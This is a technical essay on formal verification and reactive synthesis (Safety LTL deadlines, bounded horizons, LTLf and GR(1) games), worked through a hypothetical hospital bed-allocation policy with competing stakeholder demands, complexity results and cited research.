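In the simplest LTL version, one answer closes every open request, but the association presumably wants each patient to get an answer. If a finished policy is checked without probabilities, the monitor can follow just one request, because the search tries every possible choice of request. The monitor then still needs only 31 values, provided the model records which request each answer belongs to. A shield or a synthesis program must track all the requests at once. With 40 open requests and a separate counter for each, it would need 200 Boolean variables.

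Even with the simple monitor, the checker has up to 31,000,000 pairs to search, which takes about five minutes at the same speed, compared with twenty seconds for the open-ended demand. So a deadline may slow the check for a hospital that only wants to check a finished policy. A deadline helps when the hospital wants a shield or a synthesised policy, because it can then use the simpler methods for safety properties.

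### Choosing the number

The association now has to choose a deadline, and it may not know a good one. If the deadline is too short, no policy can meet it. Suppose the staff can answer at most five requests an hour and the world model allows 200 requests to arrive in one hour after a major accident. The last patient then waits about 40 hours under any policy. The association could make an exception for such surges, but it would need another number to define a surge, and the monitor would have to count arrivals.

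A barely achievable deadline can distort the policy's decisions. A routine request that has waited 30 hours must get an answer before an urgent one that has just arrived. The policy could also meet the deadline by refusing every request in its thirtieth hour, since a refusal is an answer. To prevent this, the association would have to say which answers count.

A deadline that is too long gives the association little protection. With a limit of 720 hours, a policy may leave every patient waiting for almost a month. The monitor is also larger, with 721 values and ten Boolean variables, so the guarantee takes more computation to check.

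When some events are random, there may be no deadline that every run meets. Suppose each open request has exactly a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer each hour, whatever happened before. Every patient gets an answer with probability one, but for any deadline, some runs exceed it. About 4 per cent of requests would miss a 30-hour deadline. The association might accept a policy that meets the deadline for 95 per cent of requests, but that demand adds a percentage to the deadline and requires a probabilistic check.

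The hospital could help by testing different deadlines on the current policy. Ten checks are enough to find the shortest deadline of up to 720 hours that the policy meets, if there is one. The result might be 52 hours, which would describe what the hospital does now. The association would still have to decide how long patients can reasonably wait.

A deadline also guarantees a response only if the system keeps running. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, consider runs that may end, where a policy succeeds if the demand holds on some finite beginning of the run. They prove that if a policy can meet a safety demand in this sense, it can do so by stopping after the first step. A hospital system that shuts down after an hour would meet the 30-hour deadline, because no request would yet be overdue.

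### Constructing a policy from safety demands

Realizability, the yes-or-no part of synthesis, is the question of whether some policy meets the demand however the environment behaves. Even simple safety demands can be unrealizable. For example, a party might demand that the hospital reserve a bed in a given hour exactly when an emergency will arrive in the next hour. An observer can check every run afterward, but no policy can comply without predicting the future.

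Safety LTL is the part of LTL in which parties apply "not" only to plain statements and don't use "until" or "eventually". They can use "next", "always" and "release", which requires one condition to hold up to and including the moment when another first becomes true, or for ever if it never does. Every safety property that LTL can express has a formula in this language, so a simple check on how a formula is written can enforce a safety-only limit.

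As in synthesis from full LTL, a program builds a deterministic automaton, here one that recognises the bad prefixes, and then solves a game on it. Artale and colleagues note that solving the game takes only linear time. In the general method, however, the automaton can grow exponentially twice, once when the program translates the formula and again when it makes the automaton deterministic. The problem is therefore in 2EXP, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

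Researchers have disagreed about whether both exponentials are necessary. Arteche and Hermo (2022), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, announced a proof that the problem is EXP-complete, meaning that one exponential is enough and, in the worst case, unavoidable. This would have refuted a conjecture that the problem is 2EXP-complete, like synthesis from full LTL. They translated each formula into a simpler one with extra variables, which was supposed to be realizable exactly when the original was.

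The translation of "or" fails on a small example. Every run satisfies "An emergency arrives in the next hour, or none does", so every policy meets it. The translated version requires the policy to choose one half at the start and then make it true. No policy can meet this requirement, because the environment can always make the chosen half false.

Artale and colleagues then claimed that the problem is 2EXP-complete after all, and noted that Arteche and Hermo had acknowledged a flaw in their article. But in *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (2024), Arteche and Hermo reported that both completeness proofs were incorrect and left the question open. The abstract of Artale and colleagues' March 2025 revision still claims 2EXP-completeness. Unless the revised proof is correct, it remains unknown whether the worst case requires singly or doubly exponential time.

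The difference is very large in principle, but the problem is EXP-hard on either view, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

The way a party writes its demand also matters. Every safety property that LTL can express can be written as "always" followed by a statement about the past. The association could write its deadline as "it is never the case that a request came 31 hours ago and no answer has come since". Artale and colleagues report that the problem is EXP-complete for formulas of this form, because a program can build the deterministic automaton with only one exponential increase. The designers could therefore require this form without excluding any safety property that LTL can express. However, some demands might become exponentially longer when rewritten. Artale and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a mirror-image translation has this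 effect.

A short formula with a deadline can also require a large monitor. Without special notation, users must write out a 30-hour deadline as "an answer now, or in one hour, or in two hours", and so on. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (2023) extends Safety LTL so that users can write the number in binary. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the longest deadline they can state, and a monitor that counts the hours grows with the deadline. Arteche and Hermo point out that, for a closely related safety language, writing the bounds in binary raises the worst-case complexity from EXP to 2EXP.

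Some methods can avoid counting. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez, 2022) uses a tableau, a tree of formulas that records what the system still has to do. At each step, the method separates what must hold now from what must hold later, and branches on the environment's choices. A branch succeeds when its remaining obligations lead back to ones already covered. One of the paper's examples corresponds to a rule that a ward must stay closed for 2¹⁰⁰ hours after an infection alarm. A monitor that counted the hours would need about 10³⁰ states, but the tableau method reaches an answer after two successive states. The example favours the method, since keeping the ward closed for ever obviously works, and the problem is still EXP-hard in general for the paper's specification language.

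Solving the safety game takes little computation once the automaton exists, but constructing the automaton may take far more. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis Using Mode Decomposition* (2023) identifies this construction as a performance bottleneck for large formulas. At the hospital, twenty parties with one 30-hour deadline each could produce up to 31²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁹) combinations of monitor values, even though each party's demand is short and passes the safety-only limit.

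## What does a bounded horizon leave out?

The association's 30-hour deadline limits how long one request can wait, but it still covers a request that arrives ten years from now. A bounded horizon leaves that later request out. For example, the hospital might try to save computation by guaranteeing nothing beyond the next 168 hours. What the parties lose depends on whether the hospital bounds the demand, the search or the run, since people use "bounded horizon" for all three.

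### Demands about a fixed number of steps

In bounded LTL, every "always", "eventually" and "until" is limited to a stated number of steps. The nurses could demand that occupied beds never exceed capacity in the next 168 hours. The association could demand that every request in the next 138 hours get an answer within 30 hours, which also covers 168 hours in total. These limits are shorthand for repeated uses of "next", so bounded LTL is a fragment of LTL.

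Demands of this kind are bounded properties, which means that for some number k, the first k steps of a run always settle whether it complies. *Variations on Safety* (Kupferman, 2014) explains that the bounded properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety properties. A co-safety property is the counterpart of a safety property, and every run that satisfies it is certain to do so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. An example is "the hospital opens an extra ward at some point."

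If a property is bounded, every violation and every success shows by step k. Conversely, a property is bounded if every run reveals its success or violation after finitely many steps. To see why, call the beginning of a run undecided if some continuations satisfy the property and others violate it, and suppose there were undecided beginnings of every length. Only finitely many things can happen at each step, so we could build an infinite run by always choosing a step that leads on to undecided beginnings of every length. Every beginning of this run would be undecided. But the run either satisfies or violates the property, so one of its beginnings must already settle the outcome, which is a contradiction. Undecided beginnings therefore have a maximum length, and that length gives the bound.

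The argument fails if one step can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a doctor may write any whole number n in a patient's record, and a review must take place exactly n days later. Whether a run meets this requirement is always decided after finitely many days, but no single horizon is long enough for every run.

Under this limit, the nurses can only have a guarantee that occupied beds stay within capacity for a week, whereas under the safety-only limit the guarantee had no end date. "Occupied beds never exceed capacity" is a safety property but not a co-safety property, because even if it holds for the first year, there may be 101 patients in the second.

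A less restrictive rule would let the 168-hour window move with the run. Kupferman calls a property k-checkable if a run satisfies it exactly when every stretch of k consecutive steps is on a list of permitted stretches. The capacity demand needs a window of one step, the nurses' rota rule needs 25, and the association's deadline needs 31. All three would then apply for ever, and each would remain a safety property. Monitors for such demands can also share one record of the last k steps, however many parties there are. With ten plain statements and 168 hours, the record takes 1,680 bits, which is very little memory for a program that monitors the hospital as it runs. A model checker that had to explore every possible record could face 2¹⁶⁸⁰ combinations.

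### Searches that stop after a fixed number of steps

In bounded model checking, the parties' demands stay as they are and the checker limits its own search. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2004), in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, describe the method. For the capacity demand and a search depth of k, the checker writes a formula of this shape:

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and ... and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and [overfull(s₀) or ... or overfull(sₖ)]

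Here s₀ to sₖ stand for the hospital's states in successive hours. The formula has a solution exactly when some run overfills the hospital within k hours, and the solution describes that run. Twenty yes-or-no variables are enough to number 1,000,000 states, so a 168-hour search needs 169 copies of them, or 3,380 variables. A satisfiability solver then searches for values of these variables that make the formula true. If it finds none, the checker increases k and tries again.

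If the checker searches to k = 168 and finds no violation, the nurses know only that no run overfills the hospital in the first week. But every pairing of a finite model with an LTL demand has a completeness threshold, a depth beyond which a search that finds no violation proves that the demand always holds. For the capacity demand, the threshold depends on the diameter of the graph, the longest of the shortest paths between any two reachable states. If the hospital can get from its starting state to any reachable state within 200 hours, a search to depth 200 shows whether it can ever be overfull.

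"Eventually" demands need a different measure, because a violation is a path into a loop. Clarke and colleagues showed that a threshold for any LTL demand can be derived from the product of the system and the automaton for violations. The shortest violation runs to an accepting state and then loops back to it, and the product's diameter limits the length of both parts. Another valid threshold is one more than the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. The checker can use whichever is smaller. The two can differ greatly. A hospital whose occupancy can change completely within days has a small diameter, but a path that visits nearly all of its 1,000,000 states once would last about 114 years.

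The threshold makes a bounded search complete, but the search may still take a lot of computation. Clarke and colleagues point out that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the demand, so in practice people use an overestimate. The overestimate can be exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables, and the solver may need time exponential in the size of the resulting formula, so in the worst case this standard form of bounded checking is exponentially slower than ordinary model checking. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell (2012), in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, found that a wide range of demands have thresholds that grow either in proportion to the recurrence diameter or much faster. For demands about finite runs, the growth is either linear or exponential.

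Engineers mostly use the method to find errors, since a shallow error needs only a shallow search. It can also prove things about software, because many loops in programs end quickly. The checker adds an unwinding assertion, which tests whether any run could go round a loop more often than the bound allows. If the test passes, the bound has excluded nothing and the result is unconditional for that program, according to *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026). *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,005 such checks from 24 open-source projects. Just over half set explicit loop bounds, and the largest bound in a check was typically two. Of the 1,948 checks that finished when run, only two reported that a bound was too small. However, the checks cover mostly single functions, and 63 per cent restrict the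 inputs, which may be why so many loops are short.

A hospital's allocation system has a main loop that repeats every hour and never ends, so an unwinding assertion on that loop would always fail. Its designers need either a completeness threshold or an argument that doesn't go step by step.

### Runs that end

LTLf uses the same operators as LTL, but on finite runs whose length is not fixed in advance. "Eventually" means by the end of the run. If each patient's stay counts as one run, the association could use LTLf to require that a patient get an answer during the stay, without setting a deadline.

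The change of meaning affects long-term demands. In LTL, "always, eventually the urgent queue is empty" means that the queue empties again and again, forever. In LTLf it means only that the queue is empty at the last step, because no later step remains in which it could empty. A policy could therefore satisfy the LTLf version by letting the queue grow for months and clearing it once, at the end.

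De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues studied synthesis for demands on finite runs in *Finite-trace and generalized-reactivity specifications in temporal synthesis* (2023). The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, just as for full LTL, so restricting runs to finite length simplifies the construction but does not improve the worst case. The program still needs a deterministic automaton, but for finite runs it can build one by the textbook method, in which each state stands for a set of states that the original nondeterministic automaton might be in. It can then shrink the result to the smallest equivalent automaton. For infinite runs, building the deterministic automaton is much more intricate, and De Giacomo and colleagues report that no known algorithm for it handles large problems well.

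They also combined LTLf tasks with GR(1) assumptions about the environment. Suppose the task is to find a patient a bed, and the assumption is that discharges free a bed infinitely often. The program turns the task into an automaton and sets up a game on it between the policy and the environment. The environment wins if it can satisfy the assumption while preventing the task from ever being finished. Otherwise, a winning policy exists. Solving the game takes time quadratic in its size, so nearly all the difficulty is in building the automaton.

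GFSynth beat Strix, the winner of the main LTL category in a 2020 synthesis competition, on two families of robot problems. In one, a robot searches the rooms off a circular hallway. Strix's running time grew exponentially with the number of hallway sections, while GFSynth's grew about linearly. In the other, a robot carries parts to workstations. Strix mostly took about ten times as long as GFSynth and failed at five stations. These problems are small, with at most four hallway sections and five stations. Where GFSynth failed, it failed to build the automata.

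In this framework, the environment must always follow its safety rules, but the policy must follow its own only until it finishes the task. That suits a robot with a single errand. At the hospital, though, once the policy had found the patient a bed, it would no longer have to respect the capacity limit.

### Where a horizon saves computation

For a finished policy on a finite model, a horizon may save no computing time. Suppose the policy and the world model form a Markov chain and the regulator wants to know the probability of ever reaching a harmful state. The program can find it by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state, where a state's probability is the weighted average of its successors' probabilities. This takes polynomial time and needs no horizon. With a horizon of T hours, the program instead goes through all the arrows T times. At the speed assumed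 earlier, each pass over the hospital's ten million arrows takes ten seconds, so a one-week horizon takes 28 minutes and a one-year horizon takes about a day.

A horizon can even make the problem harder. When doctors' choices are left open, as in the hospital's Markov decision process, the checker must find the worst case over all their choices. Without a horizon, linear programming finds it in polynomial time, because the worst choices depend only on the current state. With a horizon, they may also depend on how many hours remain. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, if the horizon is written in binary, it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given first choice maximises the probability of reaching a target within the horizon. A year's horizon, 8,760 hours, takes only 14 binary digits, but the work grows with the number of hours. If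 the horizon is small compared with the model, the problem again takes polynomial time. The paper leaves open the exact complexity of deciding whether some sequence of choices pushes an expected total past a given threshold, which is closer to what a regulator would ask.

A bounded horizon saves far more computation when the policy can't see the whole state. The hospital's policy might see test results but not which patients carry an infection, so it has to act on everything it has observed so far. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy in this case is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is no longer than the size of the model. A program can explore the possible histories one at a time, remembering only the current one. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the corresponding problem without a horizon is undecidable, so no program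 can always tell whether some policy would bring an outbreak under control with a probability above, say, 95 per cent.

This result concerns synthesis. If the hospital already has a policy with finite memory, the checker can pair each model state with each memory state and proceed as before. The problem is also decidable if a party requires an event to be impossible, not just improbable, because the program then only has to track the set of states the hospital might be in.

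A bounded horizon also helps when a system has infinitely many states. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (2014), by Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, considers systems with continuous quantities, such as the energy stored in two towns that share a power plant. With a horizon, one can work backwards from the last step, averaging over the possible next states each time. Without one, the paper relies on functions similar to the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability. Such a function assigns a number to each state, and if that number does not rise on average from one step to the next, the function gives a bound that holds for all time. Someone has to find a suitable function first, and for requirements that something happen infinitely often, the paper offers a method only for systems that are stable in a certain sense.

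With a neural policy and continuous inputs, a verifier that looks several steps ahead may have to chain together one copy of the network for each step. Over 168 hourly steps, a network with 300 ReLUs becomes one with 50,400, so a short horizon keeps the problem much smaller. The alternative is to find a region of states and prove that one step of the policy from anywhere in the region stays inside it. This proof needs only one copy of the network and holds for any number of steps, but the hard part is then finding the region.

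### One chance in 10,000

Suppose that in every hour, independently of the past, the policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of placing an infectious patient on an open ward. The chance that this happens at least once in T hours is 1 − 0.9999ᵀ, which is about 1 per cent over 100 hours and 63 per cent over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A regulator who sets a limit of 2 per cent over 168 hours would correctly calculate a chance of 1.7 per cent and approve the policy, even though it will probably cause an incident within 14 months.

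The regulator can't drop the horizon, because with a constant hazard, however small, the probability of an eventual incident is one. A numerical bound on an event that can always happen must therefore refer to a period, and the choice of period determines how much cumulative exposure the guarantee leaves out.

Here anyone who knows the hourly figure can work out the yearly one. Depletion is harder to spot. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 doses of a drug, uses ten more each day than it receives, and must keep the stock above 1,000 for the next 168 hours. The policy passes easily on the first day, although the stock will fall to 1,000 after 400 days. Slow drift can also go unnoticed. If the average wait grows by three minutes a week, the policy meets a demand that weekly growth not exceed five minutes, but after five years the average wait is 13 hours longer.

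Synthesis can make this worse, because a program that constructs a policy for 168 hours doesn't have to account for what happens afterward. The policy might meet the capacity demand by postponing every planned admission until after hour 168.

### Checking again as time passes

The hospital could repeat the check every day or every hour, verifying the policy for the next 168 hours from the current state. This rolling horizon covers much of what a single check misses, but only under certain conditions.

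The horizon has to be longer than the time needed to react. For the drug stock, the daily check first fails around day 393, a week before the stock reaches the limit. If the supplier takes 30 days to deliver, that warning comes too late, and the horizon would have to be more than 30 days.

The check must also carry forward what has accumulated. A weekly check that compares the end of each week with its beginning never detects the growing wait. A check that compares the wait with its level on the first day, and allows an increase of one hour, flags the growth after about 20 weeks. This requires the world model to include the original level, just as a demand about exposure requires it to include a patient's exposure so far.

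A limit on the probability of an incident has to be divided among the windows being checked. If the regulator wants at most a 1 per cent chance of an incident in 10,000 hours, and the hospital checks 100 hours at a time, allowing 1 per cent in each of the 100 windows could put the total risk far above the regulator's limit. Allowing 0.01 per cent in each would be enough to meet the limit, and the policy above exceeds that allowance a hundredfold. If the hospital has no planned end, the allowances have to shrink from window to window so that their sum stays finite, and a policy with a constant hazard will eventually fail.

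A failed check is useful only if a safe course of action remains. Control engineers address this in model predictive control, a method that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. They can require each plan to end in a region where a simple fallback rule keeps the system safe indefinitely. If a later check finds no new plan, the system completes the old one and then follows the fallback. Short checks can then guarantee a safety demand for all time, but only if somebody has proved, without a horizon, that the fallback works. For the capacity demand, the fallback might be to stop planned admissions and divert ambulances.

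Repeated checks do not recover the association's original demand. If a patient has no answer this week, one may still come later, and the same will be true at next week's check. Repeated checks also miss effects that the world model leaves out, such as antibiotic resistance that builds up over years of sending patients to the same wards.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a fallback of this kind, a safe mode for systems whose clearance runs out. A hospital can't stop allocating beds, so its safe mode would presumably be that staff take over. If they haven't allocated beds by hand for several years, the fallback may have become less safe, but a check that looks one week ahead would assume they still have the skill.

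## How many real requirements fit into GR(1)?

The safety-only limit forces the patients' association to choose a deadline, and a bounded horizon gives it no guarantee for requests that arrive after the horizon ends. GR(1) allows "eventually" without a deadline or an end date, and synthesis still takes only polynomial time in the number of states. But all the parties' demands have to fit into one formula of a fixed shape.

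### The shape of the formula

A GR(1) specification describes the hospital with yes-or-no variables. The environment sets some of them, such as "a request arrives" or "a doctor signs a discharge", and the policy sets the others, such as "offer a bed on ward 3". The formula then has this shape:

(S and always T and infinitely often a₁ and ... and infinitely often aₘ)
implies
(S′ and always T′ and infinitely often g₁ and ... and infinitely often gₙ)

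The part before "implies" contains the assumptions about the environment, and the part after it contains the policy's guarantees. S and S′ describe the first hour. T and T′ may compare one hour with the next, but can't look further ahead. Each a and each g describes a single hour. A small specification for the hospital might look like this:

| Part | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the policy |
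|---|---|---|
| Start | No ward is over capacity | No offer is outstanding |
| Every step | At most five requests arrive per hour | Occupied beds never exceed capacity |
| Infinitely often | A discharge frees a bed | The urgent queue is empty |

The "1" in GR(1) means that there is only one implication. "Generalized" means that each side of it may list several "infinitely often" conditions.

### Solving the game

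In the synthesis game for such a formula, the environment sets its variables every hour, and the policy responds by setting its own. The policy wins a run if it keeps its guarantees or if the environment breaks an assumption.

The algorithm relies on one operation, which we can write as force(S). It gives all the states from which the policy can make sure that the next state is in the set S, whatever the environment does. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, set out the standard algorithm, which applies the following rule over and over for a guarantee gⱼ and an assumption aᵢ:

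X = (gⱼ and force(Z)) or force(Y) or (not aᵢ and force(X))

X, Y and Z are sets of states, and the program computes them in three nested loops:

1. Z starts as the set of all states. It shrinks until it contains only the states from which the policy can win.
2. The program takes the first guarantee, g₁, and builds a set Y, which starts empty. Y collects the states from which the policy can reach g₁ and then remain in Z, or else win because an assumption fails.
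3. To enlarge Y, the program goes through the assumptions one at a time. For each assumption aᵢ, it sets X equal to Z and applies the rule until X stops shrinking. From the states that remain, the policy can either make progress towards g₁ or stay for ever in states where aᵢ is false. The program adds them to Y.
4. When Y stops growing, it becomes the new Z, and the program moves on to the next guarantee. It finishes when a full round through the guarantees leaves Z unchanged.

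If the starting state is in the final Z, some policy meets the specification, and the program can build one from the sets it has stored. That policy works towards g₁ until g₁ holds, then towards g₂, and so on through gₙ, after which it returns to g₁.

Step 3 is the least obvious. Suppose that every bed is full, one urgent patient is waiting, and the guarantee is that the urgent queue is empty infinitely often. The policy can't force the queue to empty, because the environment may not discharge anybody in the next hour. But it can wait and give the patient the next bed that a discharge frees. If no discharge ever comes, the assumption that discharges free a bed infinitely often has failed, so the guarantee no longer has to hold. The last part of the rule adds this state to Y because waiting is safe in both cases.

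Maderbacher and Bloem explain why the number of rounds grows only with the square of the number of states, rather than the cube, even though the program has three nested loops. Z never gets larger, so the sets X from one outer round are still large enough for the program to start from in the next, instead of beginning again from Z. The total time is O(nmN²), where m is the number of "infinitely often" assumptions, n is the number of "infinitely often" guarantees, and N is the number of states.

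Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles N, which can quadruple the time. The time is polynomial in the size of the game, and a short specification can describe a very large game.

### Turning "eventually answered" into GR(1)

The association's demand, "always, if a request arrives, then eventually an answer follows", does not have the GR(1) shape, because "eventually" occurs inside an "if ... then". One extra variable solves the problem. Call it "open", and let the specification fix its value completely:

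- At the start, "open" is false.
- If "open" is false and a request arrives without an answer in the same hour, "open" is true in the next hour.
- If "open" is true and no answer comes, it stays true.
- If "open" is true and an answer comes, it is false in the next hour.

The association's guarantee is then "infinitely often, 'open' is false". If some request never gets an answer, "open" stays true forever and the guarantee fails. If every request gets an answer, "open" keeps returning to false and the guarantee holds.

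As with the deadline, this version lets one answer close every open request. To track 40 open requests separately, the hospital needs 40 such variables, whereas the 30-hour deadline needed 200.

### A test on 55 patterns

Other demands need other translations. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of patterns that recur in specifications, which suggests what engineers usually ask for. It combines eleven kinds of demand with five scopes to give 55 patterns, each with an LTL formula. The kinds include "p never happens", "s responds to p" and "p happens at most twice", and the scopes include "always", "before r" and "between q and r". The capacity demand and the association's demand are in the catalogue.

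Maoz and Ringert's *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns* (2015) tested how many of the 55 patterns fit into GR(1). Their method generalises the "open" variable. For each pattern, they looked for a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. GR(1) can express such an automaton because extra variables can record its current state, step conditions can describe its moves, and "infinitely often in an accepting state" is already a GR(1) guarantee. An automaton with eight states needs three yes-or-no variables.

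Finding the smallest such machine takes a lot of computation, so they did it once for each pattern and saved the results as templates. One program translated the LTL formula into a more general kind of deterministic automaton. Another used a satisfiability solver to find the smallest equivalent Büchi automaton or show that there is none. Their own program then generated the GR(1) template. The choice of translator greatly affected the automaton's size. For one pattern, one translator produced an automaton with 2,184 states and another produced one with 40, while the smallest Büchi automaton has six.

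Maoz and Ringert also checked the templates against the original formulas with a model checker. Three of the first templates were wrong, one for a pattern and two for negated patterns, because the translator had produced incorrect automata. They repeated those translations with the other tool and then confirmed all the templates.

Of the 55 patterns, 52 fit into GR(1). Of those 52, four need one extra variable, 25 need two and 23 need three. The negations of 41 patterns also fit. A party can replace p, q and r in a pattern with any statement about the present or the past, but not with one that uses "eventually" or "until".

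The three exceptions all allow a run to comply because something becomes true at some unspecified moment and stays true for ever. A simpler demand of this kind is that the hospital eventually stop using corridor beds for good. If a deterministic Büchi automaton could recognise the runs that comply, it would have to reach an accepting state after a long enough period without corridor beds, because that period might last for ever. If the hospital then used a corridor bed for one night and began another such period, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. If this pattern repeated for ever, corridor beds would come back infinitely often and the automaton would still accept the run, which it shouldn't.

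One of the exceptions may be an exception only because of how the catalogue formalizes it. The pattern is "after q, s comes before p", which at the hospital could mean that after an infection alarm, cleaning comes before any new admission. The catalogue's formula requires only that there be no alarm at all, or that at least one alarm be followed by no admission until a cleaning. A hospital that cleans before the next admission after just one alarm in a hundred would therefore comply. Most parties would presumably mean every alarm, and that version fits into GR(1) because it is a safety property.

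The exceptions also seem to be rare. Maoz and Ringert report that only one of the 555 instances in the survey behind the catalogue had the form of the infection-alarm pattern. The other two exceptions did not occur in the survey, and the catalogue lists them only to complete the grid.

This is good evidence that GR(1) covers most of what engineers have written in LTL. However, Maoz and Ringert note that the specifications in the survey came from model checking. Engineers who write for synthesis may need other patterns, and Maoz and Ringert knew of no study that compared the two. Omissions also matter more in synthesis than in model checking. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) describe trying out a synthesised controller on a Lego forklift. It lifted cargo when it was already carrying some and destroyed the lifting mechanism. None of the guarantees had ruled that out, so they added one.

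Also, the survey could only include demands that somebody had already written in a formal language. All 55 entries are LTL formulas, so a hyperproperty such as equal treatment could not have appeared among them. The figure of 52 out of 55 therefore does not measure how many of the hospital's twenty parties could state their concerns in GR(1).

### Twenty parties in one game

Suppose all twenty parties can express their demands with patterns from the catalogue, and each demand needs three extra variables. A model checker could still check the demands one at a time, but synthesis has to solve one game for all of them. The sixty extra variables multiply the number of states by up to 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸. The bound on synthesis time grows with the square of the number of states, so it increases by a factor of up to 2¹²⁰, about 10³⁶. The twenty additional "infinitely often" conditions have a much smaller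 effect, since the time grows only in proportion to their number.

The number depends on what the parties ask for. The nurses' capacity limit is already a step condition and needs no extra variables. If all twenty parties submitted a demand like the association's, they would need twenty variables, which would multiply the number of states by about a million. Twenty 30-hour deadlines multiplied it by about 7 × 10²⁹. So in synthesis, a party that may only use safety properties can add far more states than one that may use "eventually".

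GR(1) tools usually work symbolically, storing a set of states as a compact description and operating on the whole set at once. The worst case assumes instead that the program handles states one at a time. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, by Roderick Bloem and four colleagues, is the standard account of the algorithm and measures effort in symbolic steps.

A binary decision diagram is a common way to describe a set. It tests one variable after another and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Suppose each of the twenty parties has a monitor with eight states, one of which means "violated". Then 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, combinations violate nobody's demand. A diagram can describe all of them with sixty tests, three for each party, because it can check the parties one after another.

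*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) gives an example of the difference in practice. It specifies two versions of the forklift's controller, with 23 and 26 yes-or-no variables. More than half of these are auxiliary, and most of the auxiliary ones come from the pattern templates. The smaller version has about 8.4 million states, six "infinitely often" assumptions and three such guarantees. For this version, nmN² read as a number of steps is about 10¹⁵, which would take 40 years at a million steps per second. On an ordinary laptop, the program took 0.2 seconds to determine that a controller exists and another 1.8 seconds to construct it. The same two tasks took 0.7 and 1.3 seconds for the larger version.

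But a toy forklift with one team of designers is an easier case than the hospital. The hospital's million states already correspond to about twenty variables, so sixty more would make eighty. A symbolic step also takes longer when the diagrams are large, and diagrams stay small only if the set they describe has a simple structure. In the example with sixty questions, the parties' monitors don't affect one another. At the hospital, the parties compete for the same beds, so whether the policy can still satisfy the association may depend on how close it is to violating the demands of the nurses and the emergency department. A diagram that describes many such dependencies can grow exponentially. The forklift study therefore shows that the worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, but we can't infer from it how long synthesis would take for twenty competing parties.

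### When an assumption fails

The association's guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, every request eventually gets an answer", so its value depends on the assumptions and on who chose them.

The effect of a failed assumption depends on its kind. Like several tools, Maoz and Ringert's specification language for synthesis, Spectra, uses a strict interpretation of GR(1), under which the policy must satisfy its step conditions for as long as the environment has satisfied its own. Suppose the hospital's analysts assumed at most five requests per hour, and 200 arrive after a motorway accident. From then on, the policy has no obligations, and even the nurses' capacity limit lapses. If an "infinitely often" assumption fails instead, for example because discharges stop, the capacity limit remains in force and only the "infinitely often" guarantees lapse.

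Designers have a reason to add assumptions freely, because an extra assumption can make an unrealizable specification realizable. In Maoz and Ringert's forklift example, the environment could have kept the robot from ever reaching a station by repeatedly putting obstacles in its way. They therefore assumed that the robot would meet at most two obstacles between stations, which they considered reasonable in that setting. They also weakened the requirement to keep delivering cargo, so that obstacles or the emergency button could excuse the robot. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable, rather than to describe the environment well.

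A single designer who adds a false assumption bears the resulting loss, but with several parties the loss can fall on someone else. Suppose the emergency department wants a guarantee that no urgent patient is ever turned away, which no policy can give without a limit on arrivals. If the department adds that limit to the joint specification, the nurses' guarantee also becomes conditional on it, because a GR(1) specification is a single implication. The nurses may never have agreed to the limit, and their guarantee may not need it.

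The specification can keep the parties' step assumptions separate by including a variable for each party that records whether that party's assumption has ever failed, and by making each party's step conditions depend only on its own variable. If the parties have separate "infinitely often" assumptions, however, the specification needs several implications and generally no longer fits into GR(1). Known algorithms for games with several such implications take time that grows exponentially with the number of implications.

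A policy can also win by making an assumption fail. Suppose patients can leave the hospital only through a discharge lounge, and the policy can place patients there. It could fill the lounge with long-stay patients, so that nobody else can leave and no discharge ever frees a bed. The assumption about discharges then fails, and the policy no longer has to meet requests. The standard algorithm accepts this because it counts a policy as winning if an assumption stays false for ever, even when the policy made it false.

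A specification is non-well-separated if the system can force its environment to break the assumptions. The Spectra tools include an analysis for such specifications. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed a different solution, an algorithm whose policies always leave the environment able to meet its "infinitely often" assumptions. It needs a fourth nested loop, but its worst-case time grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's. So the hospital could rule out the discharge-lounge trick without leaving GR(1).

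### Whose demand gives way?

Sometimes an assumption fails through nobody's doing, and the hospital has to revise the specification. In a September 2026 preprint, Georgescu and colleagues study how a program could do this. The program starts with a specification that some policy can meet and a record of a run that broke an assumption. It weakens the assumptions until they allow the run. If no policy can then meet the guarantees, it weakens them too.

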